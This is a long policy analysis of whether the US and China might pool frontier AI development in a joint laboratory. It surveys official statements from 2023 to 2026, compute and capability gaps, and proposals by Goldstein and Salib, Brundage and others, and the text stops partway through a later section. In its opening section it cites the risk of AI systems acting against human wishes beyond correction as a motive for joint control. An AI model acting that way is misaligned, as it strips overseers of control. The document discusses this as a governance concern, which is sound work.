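# Would rival states ever pool frontier AI development? The political feasibility of joint control

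## What pooling would mean and who would have to agree

Pooling frontier AI development would mean that rival states, above all the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems in one project under their joint control, instead of racing to build them separately. Researchers have proposed several versions of the idea. Whether the governments would ever agree to one is a political question, separate from whether a joint project would be a good thing.

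Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the term also covers the work of building it. Companies now do that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. They produce models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that keeping weights secret and protecting them from theft are the same task, because weights are "just a list of numbers".

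Developers produce the weights by training the model, which means repeatedly adjusting these numbers to improve its output as it processes enormous quantities of data. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. Running costs rise with the number of users, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training costs the same however many people use the model. It projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A group of middle powers can split that fixed cost and get a model none of them could afford alone. The United States and China can each afford it, so a joint project between them would have to offer something other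 than savings.

Advocates of pooling mostly argue that it would make AI development safer. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are as intent as American ones on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. (American officials have lately used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) One danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of all others could slow down for safety when it needed to, which competing companies at similar levels find hard to do.

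### Degrees of cooperation

States can cooperate on AI a good deal without building anything together. The arrangements below run from the loosest to the tightest.

1. Exchanging safety information. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, jointly examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI.
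2. Agreeing limits. In 2024 the United States and China both declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.
3. Sharing finished models. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, which would let companies and governments anywhere run the model on their own machines, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Here a company does the sharing, but a foreign government gets the same thing it would get from a state: a working model, without the skill or the chips to build the next one.
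4. Running one joint laboratory among several. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI talent, to build frontier models in a partnership without the United States or China. American and Chinese developers would carry on as before.
5. Giving one joint laboratory the sole right to build at the frontier. Brundage's plan comes close. He would merge many countries' and companies' efforts into one civilian project that in time becomes the leading developer, though he claims no legal monopoly for it. A true monopoly would also require states to forbid everyone else to train models above some level of capability, and to catch those who tried.

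Pooling means a joint laboratory that either works alongside national ones or replaces them. Without a joint laboratory, each state keeps its own developers and decides alone what they build. If the joint laboratory works alongside national ones, a member state puts some of its chips, staff and secrets under shared control, but it can leave and still have an AI industry. If the joint laboratory replaces them and holds a monopoly, the state hands over that industry as well.

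The usual model for joint control is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and a simple majority decides. Under that rule, two members would deadlock whenever they seriously disagreed, while in a group of twenty, states that contributed very little could outvote the one that contributed most of the chips.

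### What would make a deal feasible

A deal is politically feasible when every actor who could block it prefers it to no deal and believes the others will keep it.

An actor's willingness to pool development depends heavily on what it expects to happen without a deal. A president who thinks his country is about to win the race will compare a joint laboratory with victory, and could reject terms that he might find attractive if he thought the race would end in disaster for everybody.

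Each state would also have to trust the other to keep the agreement. Suppose the United States and China would both rather share a laboratory than keep racing, but each suspects the other of planning to run a second team in secret. Then neither signs, or both sign and cheat. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides want fails because neither can be sure the other will keep it.

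Whether states would agree to pool development is a separate question from whether they should. A joint project might reduce the risk of catastrophe but never win approval from the US Senate. Two leaders in a hurry might also agree to one that was badly guarded or gave a few people far too much power. Brundage, who favours pooling, thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits corporate and national incentives. That view is fairly hopeful, because it assumes such a plan is possible, and better drafting will not help if the interests themselves conflict.

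### Who could block it

The two presidents come first, because nobody else can open such a negotiation or close it. Their consent would only be the start.

American security agencies have no formal veto, but they would have to vouch for any laboratory where Chinese and American engineers worked on the same model weights, and a president would find it hard to proceed over their public objection. The Economist reports that on September 8, 2026, two of these agencies, the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The accusation concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which China's commerce ministry called standard industry practice.

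Congress does have formal powers. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but Congress still has to provide the money and can pass a law forbidding what the agreement promises. The next president can also drop the agreement.

In China the decision belongs to the Communist Party leadership, headed by Xi Jinping. Fewer independent actors can veto it than in Washington, but outsiders have a harder time finding the person who can approve an agreement. Several agencies oversee AI, and American veterans of earlier talks complained to The Economist that their counterparts often came with prepared talking points and no authority to negotiate. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing suggested that the Party might set up a "leading group" on AI, a body of the sort Xi often chairs, to coordinate the decisions.

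The states would be pooling assets that companies own. In the United States, those companies include the owners of the chips as well as the AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database kept by a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its findings, estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To contribute "American AI" to a joint project, a government would have to buy out, persuade or compel the firms that hold the weights and those that hold the chips. The American firms also have far more revenue at stake than their Chinese counterparts. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

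Finally, the allies and partners whose factories supply the chips would have to agree. Nvidia designs the leading AI processors in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to American and allied export controls on chipmaking equipment. If the governments of these allies and partners disliked a US-Chinese arrangement, they could withhold the chips and equipment it needed or sell them to a competitor.

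The more the states want to do together, the more of these actors have to agree. Two testing institutes can share findings with little more than their ministers' approval. A joint laboratory that left national developers alone would need agreement from the presidents, the Party, the agencies, whoever controls the budget and at least some of the companies. A monopoly would need agreement from all of these actors and from every other state that could build its own frontier model. If Abecassis and colleagues are right that a coalition of bridge powers could build one, more governments could veto a monopoly than Washington and Beijing tend to assume.

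### The balance at the end of 2026

The United States leads China in AI models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, meaning that the best Chinese model roughly matched the best American model of seven months earlier. The gap was always between four and 14 months.

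Measurements from 2026 vary around that figure, even for a single model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. For cyber skills alone, the UK institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026).

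Kimi K3 caused a stir in July because it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in the text ranking run by the testing site Arena. Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Two assessments give reason to doubt that. A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI placed the model significantly below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that it is at least four months behind and more likely six, and that its benchmark scores probably overstate its practical performance. He adds that the months are "denser now". When progress speeds up, a shorter lag can represent the same difference in ability.

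The smallest estimates measure the gap in performance rather than in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3% by October, from 15% earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the gap between the top models as almost completely closed. These findings are compatible with a lag of half a year, because many tests have a maximum score and the last few points may represent months of work. But Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, whom China Daily also quotes, estimates the lag at two to three months, which is hard to reconcile with the test results above.

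The detailed evaluations support a lag of four to eight months between publicly released American and Chinese models. These comparisons exclude what American companies have not released, which would probably lengthen the lag. The gap may also be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible deficit at up to nine months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai has missed the planned November date for its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if a US rule of November 19 cuts it off from rented chips abroad.

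China nearly matches the United States in models but has far less compute, so the choice of measure would matter a great deal in any bargain over shares in a joint project. In September 2026 The Economist put China's computing power at one-seventh of America's. Epoch AI reached almost the same ratio in October, when it found from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. A year earlier Abecassis and colleagues gave 75% and 15%, with 5% for the European Union, but they relied on a count of AI supercomputers, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that China's share has fallen.

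China's true compute figure is uncertain because some chips are smuggled in and Chinese customers rent others abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through 2025 (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The smuggling estimate excludes the chips rented abroad, and a count by location attributes them to the host country.

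China is not close to making up the difference at home. Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also buggy and poorly documented. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

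## What Washington and Beijing have said and signed since 2023

Since late 2023, the United States and China have issued official texts on the international control of AI, and none proposes that the two countries build frontier AI together. Nearly all are non-binding, but what each side was willing to put in writing is some guide to what it might accept next.

### Statements of principle, 2023 and 2024

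Xi Jinping moved first, announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023. It is a policy statement that loosely commits China and doesn't commit any other country. The Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control, for developing countries to have a bigger voice in the rules, and for talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a reference to the chip export controls that Washington had tightened the day before.

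Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and keep meeting. Each country kept its own policies, and none accepted limits on what its companies could build.

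The Biden administration held one round of formal AI talks with China, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations came for different reasons. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, supported by the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI matters, and treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and came to discuss national security and technology.

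The United States and China cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. But General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and both of these excluded military uses.

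On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and made the most specific commitment of the period, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. It has no means of verification and covers only the decision to launch, so either military could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the people who decide.

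### The two governments move apart in 2025

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States became much warier of international statements on AI. In February, about 60 signatories, including China, endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. The declaration contained only principles, so signing it would not have restricted American developers. But the administration disliked the regulation that such documents might lead to, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

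That July the two governments published AI plans three days apart. The American AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, instructs federal agencies to export American AI systems to allies, tighten controls on chips and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan centres on the UN, open-source models, shared infrastructure and help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

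In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the existing ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. So the administration objected to an international body with authority over AI itself, but it could accept an international check on what states do with AI's products, at least where a treaty already existed.

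### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

At the first of their three meetings in 2026, held in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement and the Chinese foreign ministry later confirmed it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* (2026). The ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contains no date, agenda or list of participants. By July officials were planning a session for September, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first of Trump's presidency.

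Meanwhile, China founded the organisation that Li had proposed. The World AI Cooperation Organization began in Shanghai in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mostly from the developing world; the larger figure may include China. Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Chinese ministries released an action plan on international cooperation at the same Shanghai conference. Its eight areas include data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

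Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at the September session in New York, as part of trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

Trump took a different position in public. Roytburg notes that Trump told the UN that same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control.

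### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments released separate documents in September rather than a single signed one. The White House put out a fact sheet late on September 25, and Beijing published its own list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which match almost word for word. The two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

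The American and Chinese versions differ on two points. The American version has the next exchange taking place "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the first. They also use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence" and added that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement about terminology. Four days after the White House published its version, Trump signed an executive order replacing the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The name makes no substantive difference, but the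 White House claimed in writing a concession that does not appear in Beijing's text.

Neither version obliges a government to report anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident, and the Chinese list has no definition either. A government could therefore keep quiet about a serious accident without breaking the agreement. By mid-November neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

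AI also comes late in the Chinese list, seventh of eight items, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

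Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. American officials afterwards described two agreements on AI in spoken remarks.

Trump described one in an interview with NBC. He said he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails", which sounds more like a shared set of rules. He gave no details with either term. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

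Bessent described the other agreement on CNBC the next day. His wording, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), changed as he spoke. He first spoke of a human being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the later ones might well permit it, since a single strike is hardly a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

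China's written account supports neither claim. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The only agreement the account records is a plan for the general relationship, and it mentions no guardrails or rule on military decisions. The nuclear statement of 2024 was narrower than what Bessent described, but both governments put it in writing. Until Beijing does the same with the military rule, it is safer to treat the rule as an American description of a conversation.

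It is doubtful whether the exchange promised for November took place. On November 17 EconoTimes still listed it as due, with Bessent expecting it to cover the safety of advanced AI. The two presidents discussed AI two days later, which could arguably count as the exchange, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent mention a session of the dialogue. Xinhua had publicised the September session within days, so the lack of any mention suggests that the November session was postponed or that the summit replaced it. The US-China trade council, which came out of the same diplomacy, did hold its first meeting on November 13.

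### What each side means by international governance

When Chinese officials talk about international cooperation on AI, they mostly mean the United Nations. On September 28 a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change in China's position. The reporter said the dialogue looked more American than Chinese, because it covered only safety and warnings between particular parties, while China had long argued for a comprehensive approach that included ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping AI under human control. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, but he avoided saying whether its position had changed. In Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for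 advancing AI* (2026), China also speaks warmly of the bilateral talks, so it evidently sees no need to choose between them and the UN.

The Chinese position appeals to countries without frontier developers because it treats access to AI as part of governing it. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That principle also helps China, because the first policies it would rule out are American chip controls, which Xi was asking Trump to loosen that same week.

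American officials mean only direct talks between the governments concerned, on particular dangers and with no international body above them. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. The administration takes a similar approach at home. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes the vice president praising its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An administration unwilling to bind its own developers by law has little to offer in a treaty that would bind developers in every country.

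Beijing has supported talks on an international AI institution since 2023, which makes its position sound more open to a joint project than Washington's. But the institution described in the Chinese texts would govern AI and spread its benefits, while Chinese companies would keep building their own models. Beijing also insists on sovereignty for developing countries, and the same principle protects China's laboratories from outside control.

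### The nearest either side has come to pooling

China's plans for sharing computing power and open-source models come closest to pooling frontier development. But like the American plan to export AI systems, they would let third countries use the technology without giving them a part in developing it. Neither government has offered the other a share in its frontier work.

The lack of a proposal does not rule out private interest in the idea, because governments seldom publish a plan before sounding out the other side. American policy has also changed quickly. In July 2025 the White House planned to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and 14 months later Bessent proposed an alert system to a Chinese vice premier. But so far the administration has moved only towards steps that leave American developers free to race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced tighter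 limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

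## The view that the rivals should build together

Neither government has proposed a joint laboratory, but Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, have. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China merge leading developers from both countries to form the best AI laboratory in the world. Goldstein and Salib think each country would be safer owning half of that laboratory than trying to own all of it, and their argument doesn't depend on goodwill between the two.

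### From the race to a shared laboratory

Goldstein and Salib begin with the fear of losing the AI race. If AI becomes the most important military technology, the winner may gain unassailable dominance, and the loser could be annihilated in a war. A state that sees itself falling behind therefore has a reason to attack before its rival wins. Some commentators believe that a trailing state could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war, though others dispute this.

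Goldstein and Salib (2025) had argued against racing seven weeks earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, after DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1. Many Americans took r1 as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less. They compared the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, should run, but two runners who both start at mile zero should call the race off if they can.

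Goldstein and Salib accept that AI may differ from a footrace, where the margin of victory doesn't matter, because a bigger lead in AI could be worth disproportionately more. In their example, AI that is 5% better than the rival's might capture an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better captures 20%. But they argue that such payoffs justify racing harder only for a state that is already winning, because near a tie the first gains are worth little and the rival can match them.

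Goldstein and Salib reject an agreement between the two countries to stop developing frontier AI, despite the dangers of racing, because each would lose the medicine, science and wealth that the technology would bring. By contrast, the United States and Russia freed money for more useful things when they limited their missile launchers under the New START treaty.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because a country can limit AI without giving it up. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. They expect extremely fast economic growth even under the delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

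Goldstein and Salib then point out that a state can share a model without losing it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so the leading state could let its rival catch up instantly, and neither would hold a decisive military advantage. But a promise to share runs into the commitment problem, because either country could hand over an inferior model and develop a better one in secret. They propose that both countries jointly own the laboratory that builds the best model. Each would then have that model from the start, without relying on the other to send it.

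### OpenSeek

As an example, Goldstein and Salib imagine a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, which they call OpenSeek. It would combine the two companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property, and recruit the best researchers in both countries by offering the highest pay. In an earlier essay, they suggested that an American and a Chinese chief executive lead the laboratory, and that the two countries control it equally and share its profits equally through taxes. Both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory so that it could quickly build the world's largest stock of compute.

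The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. However, the Chinese Communist Party might not accept even a Chinese version if it were built on a shared base.

The compute to run the models is a harder problem. A country with the best weights but few chips could run far fewer copies than its rival, so Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split this compute roughly equally. They don't specify whether the split covers only the joint laboratory's chips or all the chips in both countries. Their reasoning seems to require the latter, because a country with many more chips outside the laboratory could still run many more copies.

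If the compute that runs models is distributed in the same proportions as Epoch AI's totals, splitting it equally between the two countries would cut the American share from 72% to 41% and quadruple China's. Many of these chips can also train models, so the split would help China build a competitor to the joint laboratory if it ever chose to.

Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Racing states have an incentive to spend less on safety because caution might make them lose. A joint laboratory would remove the pressure the two governments put on each other, but outside companies could still overtake the laboratory.

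Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, wants a similar pooled model for a different reason. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says about a hundred laboratories are building nearly identical models and driving up the price of everything they need. He says a gigawatt of data centres now costs $45 billion to $50 billion, up from $10 billion to $12 billion two or three years ago. He would have everyone build one model in existing data centres and let each company adapt it for its own customers. But Graylin doubts that any country can turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so he doesn't share the fear behind Goldstein and Salib's argument. If he is right, the United States would risk little by sharing, but China would gain little from joint control, since it could match each American model within a few months.

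### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Brundage would start with a small group of companies and countries and add others over time. He doesn't want them to combine their work on AI capabilities straight away, because reckless actors would probably steal the results. His plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Members develop secure chips and data centres. The goal is the highest of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which would protect weights even from the most capable states. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had yet reached the third level.
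2. They work together on safety. Companies try to break one another's models, and the members agree on tests and on how much risk to accept. Brundage gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example of a limit the public might debate.
3. They pool compute, engineers and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage considers this the most dangerous step.
4. They spread the benefits. Some users would get remote access to the best models, and others might receive the weights of weaker ones.

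One company might start by committing 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. Small steps work well for compute, which a member can withdraw if the project goes badly. They offer less protection for technical secrets, because a country that leaves keeps what it has learned.

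Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and countries important to the chip supply, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China would not be among the founders, but he says the question of China "can't be postponed for too long", given its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips. He sees a serious possibility that both powers would take part if the security work goes well and is open enough.

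In its early years, Brundage's project would look much like Belfield's, which the United States would run with its allies, leaving agreements with adversaries to the last phase. By the time China joined, the United States and its partners would have written many of the rules. Goldstein and Salib avoid that problem by making China an equal owner from the start, but they would have to persuade Washington to share before anyone had shown that the laboratory was secure.

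The two plans also treat secrets differently. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between American and Chinese researchers, like those between Silicon Valley companies when their engineers talk at parties, because they want both countries to advance together. Brundage worries that leaks would help projects outside the collaboration. He suggests dividing the most valuable technical knowledge among separate teams so that one defector could not reveal all of it, but he admits that too much division might prevent outsiders from trusting the project.

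Military use is another difficulty for Brundage. He describes a civilian project and says he is unsure what to do about military AI, though he considers allowing defensive work. Goldstein and Salib consider military access essential because, in their view, the balance of power holds only if both countries have equally good systems. If a joint project excluded military work, the two armed forces could keep racing outside it.

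### What would have to be true

OpenSeek would achieve its purpose only if it stayed ahead of every other laboratory. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others. Graylin puts American spending on AI at more than a trillion dollars a year, so the two governments would have to spend vast sums or restrain the companies left outside. If the governments restrained those companies enough, OpenSeek would become a monopoly, and many more actors could block that outcome.

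The need to stay ahead also weakens the safety argument. A laboratory with a narrow lead can't slow down for long without losing it. Brundage recognises that the number and skill of outside competitors would limit any pause, which is why he wants a project far ahead of the rest. Even a large lead might not last. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

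Each government would also have to believe that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory. Goldstein and Salib accept that both would worry about this, but they answer that the most powerful systems will need large and conspicuous facilities. They add that inspectors could pay less attention to weaker models, because the two sides would only need to know about the very best ones. They cite New START's inspections as a precedent, though these broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude from the breakdown that it is important to reduce tensions elsewhere, including over Taiwan. The breakdown also shows that verification can fail when relations are at their worst, which is when a government most needs to know what its rival is doing.

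Finding a data centre does not reveal how good its models are. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even for models that anyone can examine, estimates of how far China lags range from two to nine months. If the models were secret, the two governments could easily disagree about whether the joint laboratory was still the best.

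Brundage warns that a member with a secret project could also use its votes to slow the collaboration so that its own project can catch up. He suggests that randomly chosen people could make some of the decisions, since they would have no stake in a rival project. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to leave an important decision to them.

Finally, leaders would have to care more about avoiding defeat than about winning. Goldstein and Salib write that the "only cost" of peace on AI is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". A president who thinks his country is winning may consider that a lot to give up, and by the logic of the footrace, a runner with a big enough lead should keep running. The United States leads by several months and has about seven times China's compute, which puts it somewhere between the two cases in the analogy. Its willingness to cooperate therefore depends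 heavily on how likely its leaders think they are to lose that lead.

Chinese leaders would also need to fear defeat. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Graylin says that Beijing cares more about getting good-enough AI into its industries. A government with those priorities might still want American chips and know-how, but it would have less reason to put its best laboratory under joint control.

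### Objections and replies

Several criticisms of similar proposals also apply to OpenSeek. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. This objection applies more strongly to OpenSeek than to Plan A, because OpenSeek would also equalise compute. In an ordinary negotiation the two sides might settle on unequal shares, but Goldstein and Salib can't easily accept that, because their plan relies on leaving neither country behind to prevent a race.

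Rendall and colleagues share most of Goldstein and Salib's fears, including that a race could lead to war, but they think an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the same obstacles as past plans for international control of atomic energy. The best known of those plans is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. Rendall and colleagues place more hope in joint safety research.

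Brundage concedes that his project resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. Private companies developed AI, whereas atomic weapons came from a military programme, so the people and incentives involved are different. The supply chain for advanced chips is also highly concentrated, while North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget. The second difference would make it easier to stop other countries from competing with a joint project, but it does much less to help the United States and China trust each other.

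*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the separate problem that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any member state. Equal ownership protects the United States and China from each other, but not from the laboratory's own leaders. Brundage takes this danger seriously and would require wider approval for the most important decisions. Goldstein and Salib say little about it beyond giving the two countries equal control.

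In September 2026, Elon Musk made a much smaller proposal, suggesting that leading American and Chinese companies could evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). They could do that without sharing a laboratory, weights or chips.

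## The view that the rival must be kept out

Other researchers want states to develop frontier AI jointly, but only with their allies. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Some advisers to the US Congress have asked for an American crash programme instead. They all assume that the United States is safer if China does not help build America's best models.

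### Why particle physics is a poor guide

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" point out that rival states have shared large scientific machines before. Belfield answers that CERN, the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER do science with little direct military use. Frontier AI has many military uses, and spies can steal its weights.

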